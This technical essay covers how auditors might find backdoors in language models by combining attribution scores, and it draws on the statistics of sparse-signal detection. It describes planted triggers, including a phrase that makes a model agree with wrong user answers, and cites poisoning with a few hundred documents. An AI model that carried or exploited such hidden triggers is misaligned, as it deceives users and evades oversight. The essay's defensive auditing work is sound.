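# Finding backdoors and other rare, localized mechanisms with aggregate attribution scores

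## What an attribution audit measures and how it combines scores

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attribution techniques estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. An auditor who suspects a backdoor can run attribution on many inputs, combine the scores into one number for each part, and look for parts that stand out. Whether this can reveal a mechanism that acts on very few inputs depends on the formula that combines the scores and on the inputs the auditor has.

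In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) builds a simple backdoor by fine-tuning a small language model. The model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. If the user suggests Quito, the trained model answers Quito when the question begins with the phrase and Lima otherwise. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts remains unchanged at about 0.88.

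Suppose an auditor receives this model without knowing the phrase. The auditor runs it on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, scores every part of the network on every passage, and averages each part's scores. The result is a table with one row per part. Some rows belong to the parts that detect "Quartz ledger:" and change the answer, but those rows may well not look different from the others.

Backdoor triggers vary widely. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts its history of the subject with *BadNets*, a 2019 attack on image classifiers; later attackers used words and phrases in text, and then writing styles and sentence structures. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe coloured polygons that work only on one class of object or in one part of the image, and colour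 filters that cover the whole image. Planting a backdoor can also take very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each size of model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. The models wrote coherently without the phrase, so ordinary evaluations can miss such an attack.

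### Scoring one component on one input

A component is any part of a network that an auditor can score separately, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between token positions), or a feature that a second network has learned to detect in the first network's internal states. For each input, a component produces an activation, which is a number or vector that later layers use.

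The most direct way to score a component is activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, replaces the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how much the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right completion is "John". Nanda measures the output by the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and patches the model's whole internal state at one layer and one token position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second subject matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the relevant information moves to the final position without passing through the words in between.

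Write $x$ for the prompt, $L$ for the output measure, $a$ for the component's activation on $x$, and $a'$ for its activation on the other prompt. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = L(x;\, a \leftarrow a') - L(x).$$

Each such measurement costs one run of the network, and the number of measurements gets out of hand quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons-at-a-position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the measurement with an estimate, the activation difference times the gradient:

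$$s = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient, computed on the prompt $x$, is the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation. If an activation would go from 0 to 2 and the output measure rises by 4 per unit of activation, the score is 8. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every component. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The formula is a straight-line approximation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of its error to the omitted quadratic term.

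The replacement value can also be a component's average activation over a large body of text, rather than its value on a matched prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use this average in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, so a component scores highly when its activation departs from its usual value and the departure matters to the output. They also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A large gradient means that a component could change the output if something activated it, while a large attribution score means that the component was active and did change the output. This difference is serious for dormant mechanisms, because attribution measures only what happened on the inputs the auditor ran.

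From here on, a "clean" input is one without the trigger, as in the backdoor literature. In the patching literature, the "clean" prompt is instead the one on which the behaviour of interest occurs, which for a backdoor would be the prompt with the trigger.

### Combining the scores

Kramár and colleagues score each component separately at each token position. An audit also separates scores by input, so its basic unit, the cell, is one component at one position on one input, with one attribution score. With ten thousand passages of 1,000 tokens, each component has ten million cells, and an aggregation rule combines their scores into a single number.

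Let $s_{c,t,i}$ be the score of component $c$ at position $t$ on input $i$, and let $n$ be the number of cells per component. Five rules cover most of what an auditor might do:

- Signed sum: $\sum_{i,t} s_{c,t,i}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the signed mean, which ranks components identically.
- Mean absolute value: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,t} \lvert s_{c,t,i}\rvert$.
- Sum of squares: $\sum_{i,t} s_{c,t,i}^2$.
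- Max: $\max_{i,t} \lvert s_{c,t,i}\rvert$.
- Conditional average: $\sum_{i,t} u_{c,t,i}\, s_{c,t,i} \big/ \sum_{i,t} u_{c,t,i}$, where $u$ is 1 in cells where the component is active and 0 elsewhere.

Researchers usually sum or average attribution scores. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sums attributions over all token positions and averages over 50 inputs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average signed scores over tokens and prompts, partly to reduce noise from the choice of any particular token or prompt. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average signed effect over prompt pairs, but in their estimate they take absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts cannot cancel.

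Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give the fullest set of variants in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and score how strongly each piece influences the next. They sum these scores over the whole dataset and every valid pair of positions, then divide by the total causal importance of the source piece, a graded measure of how much the network depends on it on each token. This makes the result close to a conditional average. For cases where positive and negative scores cancel, they also compute a version that uses the absolute value of the target's activation.

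Summing scores over positions is justified because attribution patching is linear. As Nanda points out, a component's attribution over all positions equals the sum of its attributions at each one. The signed sum therefore estimates the effect of patching the component everywhere in the prompt at once. The max estimates the effect of the single most consequential patch at one cell. A sum of squares doesn't estimate the result of any experiment and is useful only as a statistic.

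The rules for combining scores can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 inputs and, for simplicity, gives each component one score per input. Component A adds 0.05 to the output measure on every input, as a component that handles general grammar might. Component B adds 8 on three inputs and nothing on the rest. Component C adds 1 on half of the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half.

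| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 500 | 24 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Mean absolute value | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Sum of squares | 25 | 192 | 10,000 | C, B, A |
| Max | 0.05 | 8 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Conditional average | 0.05 | 8 | 0 | B, A, C |

Component B behaves like part of a backdoor, yet its rank ranges from first to last depending on the rule used to combine scores. The rules that rank it low do so correctly, because B contributes only 0.0024 on average over these inputs. An auditor who wanted to know which components matter most to ordinary performance would be right to ignore B, but the average is the wrong quantity for finding a backdoor.

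The gaps are also large. For B to overtake A in the signed sum, its effect would have to appear on 63 inputs instead of three. To overtake C in mean absolute value, it would have to appear on more than 1,250 inputs. Squaring the scores helps B, because one score of 8 then counts as much as 25,600 scores of 0.05, instead of 160. B then passes A, but its effect would still have to appear on 157 inputs to catch up with C.

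The conditional average works here because B contributes nothing on the other 9,997 inputs. If B also had a second function that added 0.02 on each of those inputs, its conditional average would drop from 8 to about 0.022, below A's, while its max would still be 8. Attention heads and neurons often have several functions, so an auditor who uses the conditional average needs components that are active for only one reason, or at least a threshold for "active" that excludes minor uses.

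The max rule has the opposite weakness. Because it depends on a single cell, it would put a harmless component with one spurious score of 9 at the top of the table. Real scores are noisy, and the largest of ten million noisy scores can be large by chance. The theory of sparse signals covers how strong an effect must be to exceed that chance maximum.

### What is rare, and what the auditor holds

"Rare" can mean that a mechanism acts on few inputs, at few positions within an input, or through few components, and a mechanism can be rare in one sense but not another. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is rare in ordinary text and occupies four tokens when it occurs. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues is just as rare across inputs, but it disrupts all the text that follows its trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues used colour filters that change every pixel, partly because many detection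 methods look for a compact patch.

Summing scores over positions can hide an effect that occurs at only a few of them, even on an input that contains the trigger. Suppose a component scores 8 at one position of a 1,000-token passage and has independent random scores of typical size 0.3 at the rest. The random scores add up to a total of typical size 9.5, which is large enough to hide the 8. Taking the max over inputs afterwards does not recover it.

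Rarity across components matters at a different stage, when the auditor reduces the whole table to one verdict on the model. A backdoor that runs through a single neuron leaves one unusual row among millions. But backdoors may not be so compact. In the 32-layer model that Khilar studied, no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the planted behaviour, though the first eight layers together were. When a mechanism is that redundant, patching one component may change little, because others carry the same signal.

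Auditors also want different things. One may need to know only whether a model contains a hidden mechanism, another may want to locate the mechanism, perhaps to remove it, and a third may want to recover the trigger. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Khilar compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted version, without running the suspect model, and recovers an exact token of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value left the attack working on 97% of triggered prompts, so the method had found the trigger without locating the mechanism.

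Of these tasks, an aggregated table is best suited to locating the mechanism, because its rows are components. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the auditor also needs to know what the table looks like for a model without one. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout their programme, because a badly trained classifier that keeps mistaking one class for another can look much like a classifier with a backdoor. To recover the trigger, the auditor needs to know which input and which tokens produced a high score. A sum discards this information, but a max comes from a single cell, so an auditor who records the cell's position can go back and read the text there.

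The problem is much easier if the auditor has inputs that contain the trigger. The auditor can then pair each triggered prompt with the same prompt minus the trigger phrase and patch between the two, and the mechanism is no longer rare across inputs. If the sample in the example were 50 triggered inputs and B added 8 on each, B would rank first under all five rules. Dupre la Tour and Mossing work in a comparable position. In one case, they had 35 pairs of good and bad completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They ranked features by the average difference in attribution between the two completions in each pair, then amplified or suppressed the top 100. Many of these features shifted the model toward or away from the bad behaviour. Averaging worked well because every pair showed the behaviour they were looking for.

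If an auditor has only clean inputs, a backdoor's signal can be missing entirely, not just diluted. Suppose a component's activation is zero whenever the trigger is absent. On any two clean inputs, $a$ and $a'$ are both zero, so their difference is zero and the formula gives a score of zero whatever the gradient. Exact activation patching gives the same result. Every score in that component's row is then zero, and no aggregation rule can distinguish it from a component that does nothing. If the component is also active on ordinary text, its scores will reflect that other work but still contain no trace of the backdoor. Auditors usually lack triggered examples. Reese and colleagues assume a buyer who has to check a model that an outside supplier trained, and Khilar allows the auditor the suspect weights, the original model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it.

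An auditor whose ordinary text occasionally contains the trigger falls between these two cases. How likely this is depends on the phrase the attacker chooses. Reese and colleagues found that random combinations of words made precise triggers but were easier to notice, while common idioms went unnoticed but also appeared in innocent use. Component B, with its three inputs in 10,000, is an example of this middle case. The auditor's sample contains the evidence, but the inputs that hold it are not labeled.

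## Sum and max tests in the theory of sparse signals

Statisticians have long studied an abstract form of the auditor's problem, in which a few scores in a noisy list may carry an effect and no label shows which. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, trace it to Dobrushin, who considered a radar receiver with $n$ channels and a signal on exactly one of them. The signal can be detected only if its strength grows with the number of channels, because each extra channel is another place where noise could look like a signal. Later work allowed for more than one affected channel, and the number affected largely determines whether it is better to add the scores up or to take the largest.

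None of this theory is about neural networks, so applying it to an audit is an inference. That inference requires something that behaves like random noise, independent cells, and a known null distribution, which is the spread of scores expected when no hidden mechanism exists. Attribution scores may meet none of these requirements.

### The model and four tests

Suppose a component has $n$ cells, with scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in noise units, so that ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1. If there is no hidden mechanism, each score is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0. If there is one, it adds an amount $A$ to the scores in $n^{1-\beta}$ of the cells and leaves the others alone, where

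$$A = \sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures rarity. In a million cells, $\beta = 1/3$ means 10,000 affected cells, $\beta = 1/2$ means 1,000, $\beta = 2/3$ means 100, and $\beta = 1$ means one. The number $r$ measures the effect's strength on a scale set by the noise. The largest of $n$ pure-noise scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, or 5.3 for a million, so an effect with $r = 1$ is about as large as the largest score from noise alone. With $r = 0.15$, the effect is 2.04.

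A test reduces the scores to one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a cut-off. Three aggregation rules become tests as follows:

- Signed sum: $\sum_i X_i / \sqrt{n}$, which has a standard Gaussian distribution if there is only noise.
- Sum of squares: $\left(\sum_i X_i^2 - n\right)/\sqrt{2n}$, which is close to standard Gaussian for large $n$. Statisticians know it as the chi-square test or, in the regression setting, as ANOVA (analysis of variance).
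- Max: $\max_i X_i$, or $\max_i \lvert X_i\rvert$ if the effect could have either sign.

The remaining test is higher criticism. It goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students, about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 came out significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the two counts in standard deviations, which here gives about −0.4. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended the comparison from one significance level to a whole range of them. In terms of a threshold $t$ on the scores, their statistic is

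$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{t}\ \frac{N(t) - n\,p(t)}{\sqrt{n\,p(t)\,(1-p(t))}}.$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of scores above $t$, and $p(t)$ is the probability that a pure-noise score exceeds $t$. The numerator is the excess of $N(t)$ over $n\,p(t)$, the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of $N(t)$ under pure noise, which makes excesses at different thresholds comparable. We take the maximum over thresholds, usually those with $p(t) \le 1/2$, because we don't know in advance which one will show the excess best.

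In an example with a million cells, 1,000 carry an effect of 2.04. Noise alone would put about 233 scores above a threshold of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 15. The affected cells contribute 72 more, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations, even though none of those 72 scores needs to stand out individually.

The cut-off for higher criticism comes from simulation. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives a 5% cut-off of 4.75 for 125,000 scores and a 0.1% cut-off above 31. The second is so high because the smallest p-value occasionally makes the statistic enormous by chance. (A p-value is the probability that noise would give a score at least as large as the one observed.) Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend a modified version that ignores p-values below $1/n$, which lowers the two cut-offs to 3.30 and 4.98. But this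 version makes it harder to detect a backdoor that affects very few cells. Without the most extreme thresholds, a single affected cell adds one to a count whose standard deviation is at least about 1, so it can raise the statistic by only about 1, however strong the effect. The original version or the max is a better choice for an auditor who expects a mechanism to show in only one or two cells.

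### Which effects each test can detect

For $\beta$ above 1/2, there is a precise limit to what any test can do. Ingster derived it in the 1990s and Jin reached it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). It is

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases}\beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1.\end{cases}$$

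If $r$ is below $\rho^*(\beta)$, then as $n$ grows every test becomes no better than guessing, with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 1. If $r$ is above the boundary, some test drives both error rates to zero. One such test is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the effect, but it requires the auditor to know $\beta$ and $r$ in advance. Donoho and Jin proved in 2004 that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without requiring either value.

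They also worked out the limit for the max test, which is $\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2$ over the whole range. From $\beta = 3/4$ upward this equals Ingster's limit, so no test can improve on the max test there in the limit of large $n$. Between $\beta = 1/2$ and $3/4$, the max test requires a stronger effect than the best possible test does. The gap is widest at $\beta = 1/2$, where the max test requires $r$ above 0.086 and the best possible test only $r$ above 0.

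Component B in the earlier invented example affects three inputs out of 10,000, so its $\beta$ is about 0.88. That is well inside the region where the max test is as good as any other test.

Sum tests do badly throughout this range. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) showed in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* that the sum of squares succeeds if $A^2 n^{1-\beta}$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$ and fails if it grows more slowly, so the effect $A$ must be larger than about $n^{(2\beta-1)/4}$. If only one cell is affected, this threshold is $n^{1/4}$, compared with $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for the max test. For a million cells, the thresholds are roughly 32 and 5.3, before allowing for the choice of error rates.

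For $\beta$ up to 1/2 the same condition is good news for the sum of squares. The required effect is then one noise unit or less, and Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that no test can do essentially better: if $A^2 n^{1-\beta}/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks to zero, every test fails. The max test is a poor choice here. In simulations with a million counts, *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) found that it had hardly any power in this dense range, while the chi-square test and higher criticism both performed well. (That model has Poisson counts in place of Gaussian scores, but the same trends appeared with Gaussian ones.)

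The sum of squares is optimal when the effects may be positive or negative. If the auditor knows that every effect has the same sign, the signed sum can detect effects of about $n^{\beta-1/2}$, which for $\beta$ below 1/2 is smaller than the sum of squares can detect. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the signed sum, as component C's did. A backdoor that always pushes the model toward one answer might well give scores of one sign, provided that the output measure tracks that answer. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to use a more general measure, such as the model's loss on the text, and would have less reason to expect consistent signs.

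### Why the boundaries fall where they do

The dividing line is at $\beta = 1/2$ because the sum of $n$ independent noise scores has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, and affected cells add $A\,n^{1-\beta}$ to it. If more than $\sqrt{n}$ cells are affected, even an effect well below one noise unit moves the total noticeably. If fewer are affected, $A$ must be larger to compensate, and an effect on the scale of $\sqrt{2\log n}$ is not large enough. Going from a million cells to a trillion multiplies $\sqrt{n}$ by 1,000 but raises $\sqrt{2\log n}$ only from 5.3 to 7.4. Squaring the scores before summing them makes a strong effect easier to detect but doesn't move the dividing line. Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's classical technique of summing the logarithms of p-values also fails when $\beta$ exceeds 1/2 and the effect is no larger than $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

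The max test succeeds when the largest affected score exceeds the largest unaffected one. Affected cells have noise of their own, and some of them are lucky. Among $n^{1-\beta}$ of them, the largest noise value is about $\sqrt{2(1-\beta)\log n}$, so the highest affected score is about $A$ plus that amount. It has to exceed $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Dividing through by $\sqrt{2\log n}$ gives

$$\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{1-\beta} > 1,$$

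which rearranges to $r > \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2$. This is why the max test can find effects smaller than the largest noise score. It needs only one affected cell to be lucky, and more cells means more luck.

Higher criticism can do better because it uses more than one score. Put the threshold at $\sqrt{2q\log n}$ for some $q$ between $r$ and 1. Ignoring factors that grow only logarithmically, the number of unaffected scores above it is about $n^{1-q}$, with a standard deviation of $n^{(1-q)/2}$. The number of affected scores above it is about $n^{1-\beta-(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{r})^2}$. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore $n$ to the power

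$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - \left(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{r}\right)^2,$$

and the test succeeds if some choice of $q$ makes this exponent positive. The best choice is $q = 4r$, which gives $r - (\beta - \tfrac12)$ and hence the straight part of the boundary. It corresponds to a threshold of $2A$. That is odd at first sight, since affected scores are most common around $A$. But unaffected scores thin out faster than affected ones further into the tail, and up to $2A$ the gain in contrast outweighs the loss in numbers.

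If $r$ is above 1/4, a threshold of $2A$ would lie beyond $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Hardly any unaffected scores exceed $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so raising the threshold past it would only discard affected ones. The best choice is then $q = 1$, and the condition becomes $1-\beta > (1-\sqrt{r})^2$, the same as for the max test. The two parts of the boundary meet at $r = 1/4$ and $\beta = 3/4$.

Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that in the region where higher criticism works and the max test fails, the smallest p-values mostly belong to cells with no effect. The largest score there is therefore probably noise. An auditor can still learn whether a component does something unusual, but reading the text at the highest-scoring cell usually won't reveal the trigger, because that text will usually be ordinary. Donoho and Jin make a similar point in their 2015 review, describing the method as a way to settle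 whether any effects exist without having to identify them all. The max test needs a stronger effect, but when an effect is strong enough for it to detect, the highest-scoring cell usually gives the auditor a place to start looking.

### A million cells

The theorems describe the limit as $n$ grows to infinity, but the requirements for an audit of fixed size are easy to compute. The table gives the effect, in noise units, that each test needs to detect a mechanism half of the time, with a million cells, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and effects that are all positive and equal.

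| Affected cells | $\beta$ | Signed sum | Sum of squares | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,645 | 48 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2/3 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.5 |

The first two columns of results use the Gaussian cut-off of 1.645. With $k$ affected cells, the signed sum rises by $kA/1000$ standard deviations, so $A$ must be about $1645/k$. The sum of squares rises by $kA^2/\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000}$ standard deviations, so $A$ must be about $48.2/\sqrt{k}$. The cut-off for the max is 5.32, which the largest of a million noise scores exceeds only 5% of the time, and $A$ must be large enough to give at least one affected score a fair chance of passing it. If the auditor takes absolute values, this cut-off rises only slightly, to 5.45.

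The ranking of the three rules reverses as the number of affected cells grows. With one affected cell, the signed sum needs an effect about 300 times as large as the max does, and with 10,000 it needs one about one-ninth as large. The max has the lowest requirement up to about 420 affected cells, the sum of squares from there to about 1,160, and the signed sum beyond that. Near 1,000 affected cells, the square root of the total number of cells, all three need effects of similar size, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

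Higher criticism has no such simple formula, but we can roughly estimate the effect it needs by setting its expected excess at the best threshold equal to a cut-off of 3.3. The required effect is about 2.9 with 100 affected cells, 1.8 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. Higher criticism beats the sum of squares in the last case, but in each case at least one of the simpler tests matches or beats it. It is still attractive because the auditor doesn't know how many cells are affected, and it is never far behind the best simpler test for any of these counts.

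Combining tests is an easier way to get most of that protection. Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010), in *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, combine chi-square tests with higher criticism in a procedure that raises an alarm if any of the tests does, and it achieves the best attainable rate at every level of rarity. An auditor could combine the sum of squares and the max in the same way, running each at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The required effect would rise from 5.3 to about 5.4 for a single cell, and from 0.48 to about 0.53 for 10,000 cells. Both increases are very small compared with the increase from choosing the wrong test.

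In the earlier 1,000-token passage, the score of 8 amounts to 27 noise units. By the same arithmetic, an effect among 1,000 cells must reach 52 noise units to be detected by the signed sum, 8.6 by the sum of squares and 3.8 by the max, so squaring the scores before adding them would be enough to find this one.

Real sample sizes can be far from the theoretical limit. In 2004, Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of them with an effect of 2.04, and the review a decade later repeated this with an effect of 2. Higher criticism values with and without the effect were well separated. Simpler tests also have some power here. By the formulas behind the table, the sum of squares would detect an effect of 2.04 about 90% of the time, the signed sum 65% and the max 43%. Donoho and Jin also considered a weaker effect, $r = 0.05$ at $\beta = 1/2$, which is above the boundary and so detectable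 in theory. With a million scores, the expected excess at the best threshold is 1.6 standard deviations, while higher criticism reaches about 2.3 on pure noise. With ten billion scores, the figures are 2.3 and about 2.5. Detecting this effect reliably would take even more scores, so a boundary of this kind is better evidence of what an audit can't do than of what it can.

### What would have to hold for an audit

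A trained network is normally deterministic, so scoring the same cell twice gives the same result, and there is no measurement error to treat as noise. But a component does more on some passages than on others, and an auditor can treat the spread of its scores over a random sample of passages as noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this spread in GPT-2 Small. For exact patching effects, computed for the connections between components on individual inputs, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, it often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds a second source of variation, which also behaves like noise to an auditor who cannot predict it.

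The model assumes that ordinary scores have a mean of zero, which conflicts with these figures. If a component's standard deviation is half its mean, its ordinary scores average 2 noise units. Over a million cells, the signed sum would be 2,000, against a cut-off of 1.645. The test would therefore flag any active component, whether or not it hid anything. To test for something hidden, the auditor must first subtract the component's usual score very accurately. An error of 0.0016 noise units per cell is enough to shift the signed sum by its entire cut-off, and the average of a million reference scores is uncertain by 0.001 units.

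The sum of squares is about as delicate. Its cut-off is 2,326 above an expected total of 1,000,000, so if the auditor underestimates the noise variance by 0.23%, the test will give false alarms about half the time. This agrees with the work of Arias-Castro and colleagues, who extend their results to unknown noise levels only if the error in the estimate shrinks roughly as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An error of 0.23% in the variance would shift the cut-off for the max by less than 0.01. The max is instead vulnerable to the far tail of the distribution, where a few large ordinary scores are enough to hide an effect or imitate one. Which test is safer therefore depends partly on what the auditor knows about the noise, as well as on how rare the mechanism is.

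The independence assumption is doubtful too, because neighbouring positions in a passage share most of their context and all the cells of one input contribute to the same output. A million cells from 1,000 passages may hold much less information than a million independent draws. The assumption that all effects are equal matters less, since Cai and Wu extend the theory to effects that vary.

A more basic problem is that ordinary scores may not come from one distribution. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used several sentence templates for a task in which GPT-2 Small must choose a singular or plural verb. The components and connections that mattered fell into two groups depending on the template, with almost no overlap. If an audit contains a few sentences of one kind among many of the other, a component that works only on the rare kind would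 have a few high scores and nothing elsewhere, which is the pattern of a sparse effect. The max test and higher criticism would correctly detect this effect, but it would have nothing to do with a backdoor. The theory covers how to separate sparse effects from noise, but an auditor also has to distinguish a backdoor from many harmless sparse effects.

This makes the null distribution the hardest requirement to meet. Higher criticism requires a p-value for every score, and the max test requires the threshold that a noise score would exceed with a probability of about 5 in 100 million. One option is to use reference data instead of formulas. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) applies higher criticism to a network's activations and obtains p-values by ranking each activation among those from background inputs. But with $m$ reference scores,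 the smallest possible p-value is about $1/m$, so a p-value of 5 in 100 million would require about 20 million reference scores.

The result can also depend heavily on how the analyst constructs the null. In the 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to 3,571 gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Assuming that the standardized scores were independent and Gaussian, they got a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead recomputed the statistic on 1,000 random shuffles of the data, they got about 0.01. Both p-values are small enough to reject the null, but they differ by a factor of 200. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (Qiu, 2025) describes the statistic's large-sample behaviour for dependent or non-Gaussian scores as largely an open question.

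Neural networks at least allow an analyst to build a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, to check whether an apparent finding reflects anything the network learned. That test is too weak for a backdoor audit, because every well-trained model differs from a random one, with or without a backdoor. A better comparison is with the same component, on the same inputs, in similar models known to be harmless. Khilar's auditor has such models, but only a few, so each cell has only a few reference scores. To estimate a tail probability, the auditor would have to pool these scores across cells. Pooling is valid only if the cells share a distribution, which the results of Wu and colleagues give reason to doubt.

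## Multiple testing: thresholds, correlated scores and heavy tails

The cut-offs so far apply to a single component with a million cells. An audit tests every component in the network, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100 tests (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). An auditor who tested 100,000 harmless components at the 5% level would flag about 5,000.

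### Corrected thresholds

The Bonferroni correction runs each of $n$ tests at level $\alpha/n$, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$. This holds however the scores are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The Šidák correction uses $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$ instead, which is exact when the tests are independent. For a million scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two levels are 5.00 and 5.13 in 100 million. The matching Gaussian thresholds are 5.327 and 5.322 noise units, so the choice hardly matters.

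The Bonferroni threshold rises slowly with the number of scores because a Gaussian tail falls off quickly. It is 1.64 noise units for one score, 3.29 for 100, 4.42 for 10,000 and 5.33 for a million. For an audit of 100,000 components with a million cells each, which has 100 billion scores, it is 7.13.

Sum rules also require a correction, but only across components, because each component yields a single sum. With 100,000 components, the cut-off for the signed sum rises from 1.645 to 4.89. For a mechanism that shows in one cell, the effect required for detection by the signed sum therefore triples, from 1,645 noise units to about 4,900. The required effect rises from 48 to 83 for the sum of squares, and from 5.3 to 7.1 for the max. The max therefore has a larger advantage for very sparse effects in an audit of a whole network than in an audit of one component.

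### False alarms and false discoveries

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections limit the probability of even one false alarm. That standard is right if a single flag would lead a buyer to reject the model, but it is stricter than necessary if the auditor plans to examine each flagged component by hand, because a false flag then wastes only the time spent checking it.

For that purpose the auditor can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) sets out. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $j$ for which

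$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q,$$

and flag the components with the $j$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is then at most $q$. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends the procedure for exploratory work, where missing a real effect costs more than following up a false one. Circuit researchers use it as well: *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies it when comparing how far the circuits found on different inputs overlap.

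How much the auditor gains depends on how many components are unusual. With $m = 100{,}000$ and $q = 0.1$, the threshold is 3.89 noise units when 50 components are flagged, compared with 4.89 under Bonferroni. If only one component stands out, its p-value must be below $q/m$, which raises the threshold to 4.75. A backdoor that runs through one component of an otherwise unremarkable network is therefore almost as hard to flag as it is under Bonferroni.

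But a trained network also has unusual components that are unrelated to any backdoor. A false discovery here means a component with no effect beyond noise, so a harmless component that handles one rare sentence type counts as a true discovery. If the procedure flags 1,000 components at $q = 0.1$, about 900 of them should be unusual, and all 900 may be benign. An auditor will probably check components until time runs out, so the order of the list matters more than the cutoff.

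### When effects differ in size

The earlier argument against using the max test when more than about $n^{1/4}$ cells are affected assumed that every affected cell has the same effect. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, instead draw each effect from a distribution, keeping the noise Gaussian. If the tail of that distribution is at least as heavy as a Gaussian's, the max test is as good as any test can be in the limit of large $n$, for every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1.

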